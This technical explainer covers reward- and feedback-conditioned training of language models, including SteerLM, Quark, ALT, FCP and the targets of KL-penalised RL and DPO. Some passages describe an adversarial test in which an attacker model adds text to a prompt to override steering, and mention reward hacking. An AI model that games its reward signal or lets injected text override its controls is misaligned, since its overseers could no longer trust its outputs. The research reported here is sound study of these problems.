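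On their scale, 5.0 is five standard deviations above the mean. If the rewards followed a normal curve, about one response in 3.5 million would score that high, but the dataset had only 100,000. The model had therefore seen few such labels, perhaps none, and had to extrapolate from the pattern that larger numbers go with more helpful answers. Users of Decision Transformers must also choose a target return, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that they generally request one above the theoretical maximum, to push the model towards its best behaviour.

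Hu and colleagues show how much the label can change the output, using the question "How can I improve my time management skills?" With 5.0 in the prompt, the model gave a long list of practical steps. With 0.0, it asked what kinds of things the user needed to do. With −5.0, it wrote an unrelated instruction to produce Python code for differential equations.

The response at −5.0 is irrelevant to time management, rather than bad advice about it, such as putting everything off. The reward model gives low scores to irrelevant answers as well as unhelpful ones, so the model may have learned to associate very low rewards with irrelevance. It may also respond this way because it has hardly seen that number in training. One published example can't separate these explanations, though the team saw similar cases. Either way, requesting a score controls whatever went with that score in training, and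 outside the usual range nobody can check in advance what that is. At 5.0 the extrapolation happened to be useful, and the model came close to PPO in the team's tests. The team lists behaviour outside the training data as an unsolved weakness of the method.

A more cautious developer could request a reward of 2.5, which some responses in the data received. But a reward that is easy to reach on one prompt can be out of reach on another. Responses to factual questions with short answers may never have received 2.5, so requesting it for such a question can still differ from anything the model saw in training.

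### SteerLM: several scores at once

A single reward combines qualities that users may want to set separately. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, a method from Nvidia, replaced it with seven scores from 0 to 9. A label looks like this:

quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0

A writer of video-game villains can ask for high toxicity, and a customer-service company can ask for none, from the same model.

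In the first of four training steps, a language model learns to predict the seven scores from human ratings in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. In the second, it labels all the training conversations, including about 349,000 from Anthropic's dialogue dataset that had no such ratings. Dong and colleagues relabelled even the human-rated conversations because raters make mistakes and some are stricter than others. In the third step, a new model trains with the ordinary loss to predict each response from its prompt and label.

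Up to this point the method is offline. In the fourth step, the new model writes several responses to each training prompt under labels that request a quality of 9. The prediction model scores these responses, and the new model trains once more on them, with the scores they earned as labels. For example, a response that was requested at quality 9 but scored 5 becomes a correct example of quality 5. This single round of sampling makes full SteerLM a partial exception to training on a fixed dataset.

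Choosing which scores to request is harder with seven attributes than with one. Ten possible values for each attribute give 10 million combinations, and the training data held about 400,000 conversations, so most combinations never appeared in it. For the extra round of sampling, Dong and colleagues used only combinations that did appear. In their tests, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and the other five attributes to 0.

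With GPT-4 as judge, the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model earned 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's score on 80 prompts, and a 13-billion-parameter version earned 102.6%. A public 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF earned 94.2%. These models differed in base model and data as well as training method, so the ranking doesn't show that conditioning beats RLHF. Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) later applied SteerLM to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using nine attributes on a scale from 0 to 4.

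The SteerLM loss trains a model to predict the training text, which it can do fairly well while making little use of the attribute labels. The loss does not measure whether a response has the requested attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this gap and presents SteerLM 2.0, which again relies on text from the model itself. It samples several responses from the original model and uses a KL loss to move the policy towards those whose predicted attributes match the request.

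*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted away from the SFT model and reached a very high perplexity, whereas DPO did not. The drift is probably partly due to SteerLM's main training stage, which uses responses that other people and models wrote and has no KL penalty in its loss. The reimplementation differed from the original in several ways, so the result may not hold for Nvidia's own models.

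### Labels in pretraining since 2025

Recent work has mostly returned to Korbak and colleagues' idea of labelling text during pretraining. The easiest labels to produce need no reward function. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web source in front of it, much as CTRL had done. Prompting the trained model with Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic than prompting it without a source. This also reduced toxicity in a model trained without source labels, but by less.

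Maini and colleagues labelled only harmful text. Classifiers rated each segment of web text for safety, and the team inserted a warning tag at random positions in the unsafe segments, making up 5% of their length. Since there is no good token to start from, the model uses the tag to filter its output during generation. At every step, it considers several continuations and computes the probability that the tag would come next after each one. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood. For example, if the tag has a probability of 0.3 after "you people are trash" and 0.01 after "hello, I brought you some bread", the model discards the insult. The language model thus acts as its own toxicity classifier, though this requires looking one token ahead for every candidate.

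Models pretrained with the tag complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with about 30% for models trained with it only during instruction tuning. The 8% appears to come from the complete recipe, which also included rewritten versions of harmful web pages, refusals and moral lessons. Those additions cut the rate from 38.8% to 20% without any tags, so early tagging probably accounts for only part of the gap.

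*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of all in-text labels. A control token at the start of a prompt is part of the context, so a few hostile sentences after it can outweigh it. The researchers moved the labels into a separate network that the language model can read but cannot write to. The labels describe 844 features of the coming passage, such as its topic or style, and each feature can be present, absent or unspecified. To obtain the labels, the researchers ran the training text through another language model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They also spliced together passages from different places, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and forced the model to rely on the labels.

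In the main test, the 3-billion-parameter model had to express a concept while an attacker added text to the prompt to suppress it. One attacker was a language model that revised its added text up to eight times, and the other was a model trained for the task with reinforcement learning. A language model judged how much of the concept remained. The comparison models in the table were versions of Pythia, an open model of similar size, fine-tuned to follow the concept.

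| Method | Concept score kept under the first attack | Concepts the trained attacker suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel, labels from example texts | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Separate channel, labels from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia, SteerLM-style labels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia, plain instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |

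Without an attacker, the plain instruction had the strongest effect of the four, so the separate channel's advantage is that it better resists later text. The channel is less resistant to someone who can directly alter the model's internal activity. A smaller experiment controlled for the training data by comparing a 412-million-parameter version with an ordinary model of nearly the same size. Under attack, the labelled model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, and the ordinary one scored at most 0.83. Because the two models differed in both labels and architecture, the experiment does not show how much the labels would achieve if they were placed in the text.

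Labelling at this level of detail takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues used 5% to 10% of their computation on it, and they kept it that low only by training on the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times. They attribute their slightly weaker results than Pythia's on general benchmarks to this repetition. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining run. A good-or-bad label takes far less because a small classifier can supply it.

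## Conditional training with repeated sampling: Quark and textual feedback

A conditional model trained on a fixed dataset mostly imitates high-scoring text that somebody has already collected. Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, keeps the labels and the supervised loss but has the policy write new training text as it improves. Lu and colleagues start with a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a reward function. The policy first responds to each prompt without a control token, and the scored responses form a pool. Training then repeats four steps:

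1. The code sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into K groups of equal size. Each group has its own control token, from r₁ for the lowest rewards to r_K for the highest.
2. The policy trains on responses from all the groups, with the group's token in front of each prompt.
3. The policy responds to the prompts again, this time with r_K in front of them.
4. The reward function scores the new responses, and the code adds them to the pool.

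For toxicity, Lu and colleagues used five groups and 8,000 updates, with 16 rounds of sampling spread over them.

The code re-sorts the pool each round, so a response's label can change. A response that scores 0.8 may start in the top group and drop to a lower one after better responses are added. The top token therefore means "among the best fifth so far" rather than a fixed score. Since a fifth of the pool always carries this token, this avoids the problem Hu and colleagues had in choosing a number to request.

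### The loss, and what replaces the critic and the clip

For a response y with control token r_k, the loss is

loss = −ln π(y | x, r_k) + β × sum over positions t of KL( π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, r_k, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the response before position t, and the dot stands for every possible next token. The first term is the conditional loss from the previous section. The second is a KL penalty, with β = 0.05 in the toxicity runs. The reference model's input omits the control token, and the penalty applies to all groups, including the worst. Training draws examples equally often from each group.

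PPO's usual penalty uses only the sampled token, whereas Quark computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary. In the earlier example with "thanks" and "idiot", the exact divergence was 0.51 with the reference model first. A single-token estimate would be ln(0.5 / 0.9), or −0.59, if the text contains "thanks", and ln(0.5 / 0.1), or 1.61, if it contains "idiot".

Lu and colleagues compared the exact penalty with the single-token estimate on their toxicity validation set. Perplexity was 12.7 with the exact penalty, 13.9 with the estimate and 13.3 with no penalty, while toxicity was nearly the same in all three runs. They attribute the estimate's higher perplexity to noise. The estimate is probably also biased, because single-token estimates equal this divergence on average only for text sampled from the reference model, and most of the pool comes from later versions of the policy.

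Sorting the samples by reward shows whether a reward is better or worse than expected, which is one of the critic's functions in PPO. A sample with a reward of 0.9 gets the top reward token if most of the pool scores lower, and the bottom one if most of it scores higher. An extreme reward can't cause an extreme update, because the reward only determines the label. Quark doesn't replace the critic's other function, which is to estimate which output tokens contributed to the reward.

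Quark also doesn't use PPO's probability ratio or clipping. PPO needs clipping because its updates would otherwise go too far on one batch. Quark's likelihood loss is lowest when the policy matches the response frequencies in each group, so pushing a probability beyond that point raises the loss. The loss also doesn't depend on which version of the policy generated a response, so old samples need no correction. Lu and colleagues say they no longer have to tune settings such as the clip range and the adaptive KL schedule, though Quark adds two new settings, the number of groups and how often to sample.

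### Why repeated sampling matters

Suppose each round trains only on samples from the previous round, and training works perfectly, so that the policy reproduces the best fifth of those samples when the top token is in front of the prompt. After the first round, the policy produces the top 20% of the original model's responses. After the second, it produces the best fifth of those, or the top 4%, and after the third, the top 0.8%. If every round reused a fixed dataset from the original model, the policy would stay at the top 20%.

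The real process is slower because Quark keeps its old samples. If every round adds 100 responses, the second sort covers 200, and the best fifth is 40 of them. The 100 new responses and 20 of the old ones come from the original top 20%. The best 40 are the top third of these 120, so the top token stands for the top 6.7% of the original distribution instead of the top 4%. After the third round, it stands for the top 2.9% instead of the top 0.8%. The KL penalty slows the process further, and a real policy doesn't imitate its best group perfectly.

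In the toxicity runs, toxicity fell steadily during training in every group, including the one with the worst token. The groups stayed in the same order throughout, with the best-token group always the least toxic.

### What each part contributes

Lu and colleagues tested variants of Quark on the toxicity validation set. Their main measure was average maximum toxicity, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Untuned GPT-2 scores 0.527 on the test set. They measured diversity as the number of distinct three-token sequences divided by the length of the text.

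| Source of new samples | Groups used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the best token (standard Quark) | All | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Policy with random tokens | All | 0.286 | 12.4 | 0.84 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| Policy with the best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| Policy without tokens | Best only | 0.263 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

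The run that sampled from the original model best separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the text's source. The original model never changes, so a developer could have collected all its samples before training. The run is therefore equivalent to offline conditional training with the same loss as standard Quark. Its score of 0.291 is well below GPT-2's, so labelling alone achieved roughly 70% of the total reduction in toxicity. Samples from the improving policy accounted for the rest.

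Sampling with random reward tokens did hardly better than the original model, even though the samples came from the current policy. Four out of five samples were generated with tokens for lower reward groups, so few improved on the text already in the pool. New samples help Quark mainly when the policy is conditioned on the token for the top group.

Training on the best group alone gave the lowest toxicity, 0.115, but it raised perplexity from 12.7 to 21.9 and lowered the diversity of two-token sequences from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to the few responses in that group. The other groups seem to keep the policy's language varied, much as low-scoring responses helped Hu and colleagues' model.

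The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. If training uses only the best group, every example starts with the same token, so the token carries no information about reward. Yet the run with the token reached 0.115 and the run without it only 0.263. The two runs may differ in some other way. Lu and colleagues also did not repeat their runs often enough to give error bars, so small differences in the table mean little.

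Three settings trade toxicity against fluency:

- **Number of groups.** More groups lowered toxicity, since the best of ten groups is the top 10% of the pool and the best of five is the top 20%. The policy also moved further from the original model, and its text became slightly less fluent.
- **KL weight.** A higher β made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic.
- **Sampling frequency.** With the number of updates held fixed, more rounds of sampling lowered toxicity and raised diversity. Perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that a larger pool at first reduced overfitting, and that the push for lower toxicity later began to cost fluency.

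The test of sampling frequency provides weaker evidence that fresh samples help than the run with the original model does, because more rounds of sampling also produce more training text.

A supervised loss is also easy to combine with others. To reduce repetition in a small GPT-2, Lu and colleagues used Quark with eight groups and a reward for varied word sequences. To get both repetitive and varied text into the pool, they generated half of the new samples with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and therefore produces more repetition. They then added unlikelihood training, a loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. Human raters gave the overall quality of the text 2.77 out of 5 with Quark alone, 3.00 with unlikelihood training alone and 3.87 with both.

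### Phrases in place of tokens

Quark's control tokens are new to the model, which has to learn from scratch that r₅ goes with mild text and r₁ with abuse. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* presents ALT (alignment with textual feedback), which uses ordinary words instead. For toxicity, the five labels run from "Lowest Toxicity" through "Moderate Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity". For summaries, they are "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible". Pretraining has already taught the model something about what these words mean and how they are ordered.

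The loop is close to Quark's. The starting model responds to the prompts without a label, a feedback provider labels the responses, and the policy trains on the labelled text. From the second round on, the policy writes its responses with the most desirable label in front. With f for the feedback phrase, the loss is

loss = −ln π(y | x, f) + β × KL penalty − α × entropy

The KL penalty is the same as Quark's. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens, so subtracting it from the loss encourages varied output.

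The feedback provider can be a reward function, with its scores sorted into groups as in Quark, or another language model. For dialogue, the ALT team had GPT-3.5 Turbo choose one of four labels: "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". This avoids numerical scores, and a single label can describe both harmlessness and helpfulness.

The team also ran Quark on summarisation with the same starting model, reward model and sampling procedure as ALT, so that only the labels differed. ALT learned in fewer steps and ended with a higher reward, which suggests that the meaning of the words in its labels helps.

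Removing the KL penalty made little difference to Quark's toxicity runs, but the ALT team found that without it their toxicity policy could end up producing harmless gibberish. ALT reached much lower toxicity than Quark, so its policy may have needed a stronger restraint. For summaries and dialogue, the ALT team dropped the penalty without losing fluency, which also meant they didn't have to keep a reference model during training. They suggest that dropping it is safer on these tasks because the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning and had a clearly defined job, whereas the toxicity model had to continue text from a few words.

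### Ranking across prompts or within each prompt

Quark ranks responses to all prompts together. For summarisation, the ALT team instead sampled many summaries of each Reddit post and ranked them only against one another. They used this ranking for both Quark and ALT, and call the change crucial for training.

A likely reason is that some posts receive higher scores than others, whatever the quality of the summary. Suppose two summaries of a post about a lost dog score 4 and 5, and two summaries of a post about a disputed will score 1 and 2. Splitting all four into a good half and a bad half labels both dog summaries good and both will summaries bad. The label then only identifies the post, which is already in the policy's input, so the policy learns nothing about how to write a better summary. Training also never pairs the good label with the post about the will, so a request for a good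 summary of that post falls outside the training data. Ranking within each post instead gives one good and one bad summary of each.

Reward models trained on human comparisons are especially prone to this because their loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so nothing in their training makes scores for different prompts comparable. The Perspective API rates all comments on one scale, which may be why ranking across prompts worked for toxicity. Ranking within each prompt could even do harm in that setting, because it would put "Maximum Toxicity" in front of a polite continuation whenever the other continuations were more polite.

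Ranking within a prompt resembles the group comparisons in RLOO and GRPO, and it shares GRPO's tendency to exaggerate small differences. If the summaries of a post are almost equally good, some are still labelled "Excellent" and others "Horrible". Ranking also needs many samples per post. The ALT team ranked 96 summaries of each post and trained on only ten, two from each fifth of the ranking.

### Free-form comments

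In addition to short phrases, the ALT team tested longer comments, which can explain what is wrong with a response. They used free-form feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo to train a model to write summaries. The summaries changed a lot but didn't improve. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's summaries 51% of the time, which was not a significant difference, and to PPO's only 33% of the time.

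The team's main explanation is that the feedback was unreliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, but it was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list. They add that small models with a short context may struggle with long comments. Another possible problem is that free-form comments rarely repeat. A detailed comment may describe only one summary, whereas "Excellent" labels thousands, so the comment later added before a prompt may closely match few training examples.

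Later work had more success. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) present the feedback-conditional policy (FCP), a policy trained on written comments in two stages. In the offline stage, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B attempts each problem eight times. The researchers discard the problems it got all right or all wrong, and keep one correct and one incorrect response to each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes a comment on each response, and the policy learns to predict the response from the problem and the comment.

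In FCP's online stage, the policy sees a favourable comment before each problem, such as one praising a solution as correct and clear. The policy writes four responses, and GPT-5-nano comments on each. The policy then trains on these responses, with the actual comments replacing the favourable one. A wrong response thus becomes an example of what an unfavourable comment describes. SteerLM's extra round of sampling works in the same way, but FCP repeats it many times. Unlike Quark, FCP collects new responses for each round instead of keeping one growing pool, and has no explicit KL penalty in its loss.

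The table compares FCP's average accuracy with that of two methods that use scores. Filtering is supervised fine-tuning on correct responses only. The maths average covers five benchmarks, and the general reasoning average covers three.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtering, offline | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
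| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Offline, FCP did slightly worse than filtering, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the noise in unfiltered responses. The online stage added about 10 points in maths and brought FCP level with GRPO. As in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, switching from fixed to newly generated text made much more difference than the choice between two online losses.

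Several features of the experiment limit how far this result goes:

- The tie in maths depended on the settings. FCP reached 38.7% with four updates per round of sampling, but a version with smaller rounds and one update each reached only 35.3%.
- GRPO received its rewards from GPT-5-nano's scores, so that both methods had the same source of feedback. Developers who use GRPO for maths usually have a program check the answers, and that version might do better.
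- GPT-5-nano saw the correct answer before it commented. The offline stage also relied on correctness to choose its responses. FCP therefore needs no numerical reward, but this test did depend on known answers.
- All the results come from a single base model.

The comments were also more restricted than those in the ALT experiment. GPT-5-nano had to assess correctness, rigour, completeness and clarity, then summarise its judgement in one to three sentences without pointing to specific errors. This probably made the comments more consistent and easier to match with new requests. When Luo and colleagues switched to the casual reactions of a simulated user, such as "I am confused", maths accuracy fell by 2.5 points but stayed well above the base model's.

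After the offline stage, the policy's accuracy depended on the comment it was given. It solved 68.5% of problems on one maths benchmark when given a favourable comment first, and 17.1% when given a comment that described the solution as incoherent. The base model solved 63.8%. So training on bad responses did not stop the policy from writing good ones, as long as the comments distinguished the two. When the researchers instead trained a model to predict the comment from the response, its average accuracy in maths fell to 9.1%.

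In the online stage, comments about length caused responses to keep shrinking and the loss to become unstable. If the request was for a concise solution and the policy wrote one, GPT-5-nano's feedback often praised its concision, and training on that response made later ones shorter still. Removing comments about length from the requests solved the problem, and responses then grew longer, as they often do under GRPO. The policy can therefore drift towards any quality mentioned in favourable comments, even if it makes the answers worse.

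Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's responses higher scores than FCP's, although the two methods were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that FCP avoids reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise its score without doing the task better. That is plausible, since FCP never maximises the score directly. But GPT-5-nano's scores also covered clarity and rigour, so GRPO's responses may have been better in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

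*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) places ALT and FCP in the same line of work. It warns that a model trained to follow comments may also follow wrong ones, and notes that there is no theory yet of when written feedback makes training more sample-efficient.

Other researchers use comments in reinforcement learning instead of conditioning on them. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward models that turn a written critique into rewards for individual tokens or passages, which helps with credit assignment. It also describes Critique-GRPO, which adds responses revised after a critique to online training. The paper extends this idea by drawing feedback from several attempts at the same problem. Luo and colleagues compared FCP only with GRPO trained on scores, so their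 results don't show whether conditioning on comments works better than using the same comments in a policy gradient.

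## What distribution each loss aims at

The target of each loss in this comparison is the distribution over responses that would minimize the loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match that distribution. Two methods with the same target can still produce different models, because real training uses limited data and stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

Suppose the reference model can continue "My new neighbour knocked on the door and said" in only three ways, and a reward function scores how friendly each one is.

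| Continuation | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting: "hello, I brought you some bread" | 0.1 | 1 |
| Complaint: "your car is blocking my drive" | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Insult: "you people are trash" | 0.3 | 0 |

The reference model's average reward here is 0.4.

### The optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning

If RLHF had no KL penalty, the best policy would always produce the greeting, since giving any probability to the other two continuations lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

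π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a compact proof. The objective for one prompt is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Rearranging the definition of π* gives r(x, y) = β × ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × ln Z(x). Substituting this for the reward cancels π_ref and leaves

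objective = β × ln Z(x) − β × KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

At β = 0.5, the multipliers exp(r/β) for the greeting, complaint and insult are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.739, 1.631 and 0.3, which add up to 2.67. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.61 and 0.11. At β = 0.1, the multipliers are about 22,026, 148 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.96, 0.04 and 0.0001.

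Adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't change the optimum, because it multiplies every term and the sum by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions have the same optimum if their difference depends only on the prompt.

### What conditional training learns

For a given prompt and control token, the conditional loss is lowest when the policy gives each response a probability equal to its share of the training responses with that token. By Bayes' rule, this share is

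π(y | x, c) = μ(y | x) × P(c | x, y) / P(c | x)

Here μ is the distribution the training text came from, P(c | x, y) is the chance that response y to prompt x earns the label c, and P(c | x) is the share of all responses to x that earn it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula for an agent's actions, with the total reward as the label, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*

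If the reference model wrote the training text, μ is π_ref, and conditional training reweights the reference model just as the KL penalty does. If people or other models wrote the text, as in the dataset of Hu and colleagues, conditional training reweights their writing. The target can then be far from the reference model even before the label has any effect.

In the example, suppose a "good" token marks rewards of at least 0.5. The greeting and the complaint always get it and the insult never does, so 70% of the reference model's text is good. After the good token, the policy's probability is 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14 for the greeting, 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for the complaint and 0 for the insult. With a token for a reward of exactly 1, the policy would produce the greeting every time.

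The last column of the table is the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely continuations that would have the same entropy.

| Distribution | Greeting | Complaint | Insult | Average reward | Effective number of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| KL-penalised, β = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| KL-penalised, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
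| Conditioned on at least 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.5 |

With β at 0.5, quality improves and the text stays as varied as before, but one continuation in nine is still an insult. This matters for average maximum toxicity because 25 continuations have a 95% chance of including at least one insult. With β at 0.1, the policy almost always produces the greeting, so quality is high but the text hardly varies.

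Conditioning gives about the same average reward as the milder KL-penalised policy, but it removes the insult completely and leaves the complaint still six times as likely as the greeting. Of all the policies that never produce a reward below 0.5, the conditioned policy is the closest to the reference model, with a KL divergence of −ln 0.7, or 0.36. A KL-penalised policy at the same distance would have a higher average reward, 0.66, but would still produce the insult 7% of the time. Its average is higher because the optimum of the KL-penalised objective has the highest average reward possible at its distance from the reference model.

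KL-penalised training with β × ln P(c | x, y) as its reward has exactly the same target as conditional training, because exp(r/β) is then P(c | x, y). Rewards can also be converted into a rater's probabilities. Subtracting 1 from the example's rewards leaves the optimum unchanged and turns the multipliers at β = 0.5 into 1, 0.37 and 0.14. The optimal policy is therefore the one that conditional training would learn from a rater who calls the greeting good every time, the complaint 37% of the time and the insult 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, the rater would call the complaint good only 0.7% of the time, so lowering β has the same effect as using a stricter rater.

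### Filtering and reward-weighted regression

Filtering trains only on responses whose reward exceeds a threshold t:

loss = −ln π(y | x) if r(x, y) > t, and 0 otherwise

The target is the training distribution with everything at or below the threshold t removed, which is also the target of conditioning on a label for rewards above t. The methods differ in what they can learn from a limited dataset. Conditional training also uses the low-scoring examples, but the model has to learn a more complicated function, with a different distribution for each label. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to perform better when the low-scoring examples contain useful information, which is consistent with the results of Hu and colleagues.

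Reward-weighted regression keeps every response but gives the better ones more weight:

loss = −exp( r(x, y) / β ) × ln π(y | x)

A supervised loss that weights each continuation by exp( r(x, y) / β ) has a target proportional to μ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ), where μ is the distribution the dataset was drawn from. If the reference model wrote the dataset, this target is the KL-penalised optimum, so a supervised loss on fixed text can have the same target as PPO. For example, 1,000 continuations from the reference model would contain about 100 greetings, 600 complaints and 300 insults. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 0.5, their total weights are 739, 1,631 and 300, in the same proportions as that optimum.

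A low β, however, puts most of the weight on a few examples. At β = 0.1, the 100 greetings carry 96% of it, and in a real dataset with a wide range of scores, a handful of responses could dominate training. Hu and colleagues avoided this with β = 5, which gives a response one standard deviation above the mean only 1.5 times the weight of one that far below it. Their version is therefore close to ordinary imitation of the whole dataset, and its results are weak evidence of how stronger weighting would perform.

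PPO and reward-weighted regression also minimise different divergences from their shared target, π*. PPO minimises KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the policy, while supervised losses such as reward-weighted regression minimise KL(π* ‖ π), as Korbak, Perez and Buckley note. The two divergences have the same optimum if the policy can match the target exactly. If it can't, PPO tends to make the policy too narrow, because its objective mainly penalises producing text that is very unlikely under the target. Supervised training tends to make the policy too broad, because its loss mainly penalises giving too little probability to text that the target includes.

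### DPO: the same optimum from preference pairs

DPO starts from the rearranged formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. The Bradley-Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy under training and applying the reward model's loss gives

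loss = −ln σ( β × ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β × ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues thus train the policy as if it were itself the reward model.

In the example at β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the probability of the greeting from 0.1 to 0.277 and that of the complaint from 0.6 to 0.611. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.018 and 0.018. Multiplying their difference by β gives 0.5, the difference between the two rewards. The policy therefore implies a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%, that a labeler prefers the greeting.

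The DPO gradient gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their sentiment experiment, they also measured the reward that DPO and PPO achieved at a given KL divergence.

DPO has the same optimum as PPO only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs cover all the text that matters. If the dataset compared only greetings with complaints, the loss would fix the ratio of their probabilities but would not determine the probability of the insult. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, prove a similar condition for their own method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), whose optimum is unique if the dataset can contain exactly the responses the reference model can produce.

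DRO needs only one rated response per prompt, such as an answer with a user's thumbs-up. Its loss is

loss = ½ × ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )²

With only one response, there is no second Z(x) to cancel the first, so a separate network learns V(x). Its correct value is β × ln Z(x), which is 0.49 in the example at β = 0.5. The loss and dataset are of the kind that conditional training uses, but the target is the KL-penalised optimum.

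### A-LoL

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, bring PPO's advantage to a fixed dataset. Their method, advantage-leftover-lunch reinforcement learning (A-LoL), treats the whole response as one action and follows the gradient

− A(x, y) × clip( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), 1 − ε, 1 + ε ) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

where ∇ ln π(y | x) is the direction that makes the response more probable, and the minus sign is there because training minimises. The advantage A(x, y) is the response's reward minus the average reward that the reference model is expected to earn on the prompt. A small network on top of the frozen reference model estimates this average once, before training, so unlike PPO's critic it never has to keep up with a changing policy. A-LoL discards every response with a negative advantage.

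In the example, the reference model averages 0.4, so the advantages are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4, and the insult is filtered out. If examples are drawn evenly and the clipped ratio is fixed at 1, a variant Baheti and colleagues also tested, the target is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A-LoL thus combines filtering with weighting. Baheti and colleagues also draw high-advantage examples more often, which shifts the target further towards the greeting.

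### When a high score is partly luck

The conditional targets so far assume that a given text always gets the same score. Suppose each label comes from one user, and users give the greeting a thumbs-up every time, the complaint half the time and the insult never. The average ratings are still 1, 0.5 and 0. By Bayes' rule, texts with a thumbs-up include 0.1 greetings for every 0.3 complaints, so a model conditioned on a thumbs-up produces the complaint 75% of the time. Its outputs get an average rating of 0.625 rather than 1, because many of the complaints with a thumbs-up in its training data happened to be rated by users who liked them.

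*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this problem with a gambling game. One action always pays 1, while another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the recorded games that paid 1 used the gamble, so a model conditioned on a payoff of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. Training on more data does not raise this average.

Reward-weighted regression has the same weakness. With individual thumbs-up ratings and β = 0.1, its target in the example is also about 25% greetings and 75% complaints, because half the complaints get the full weight of a perfect rating. PPO's objective and DRO's squared loss depend only on the average rating of each text, so random noise in the ratings slows learning but doesn't change their target.

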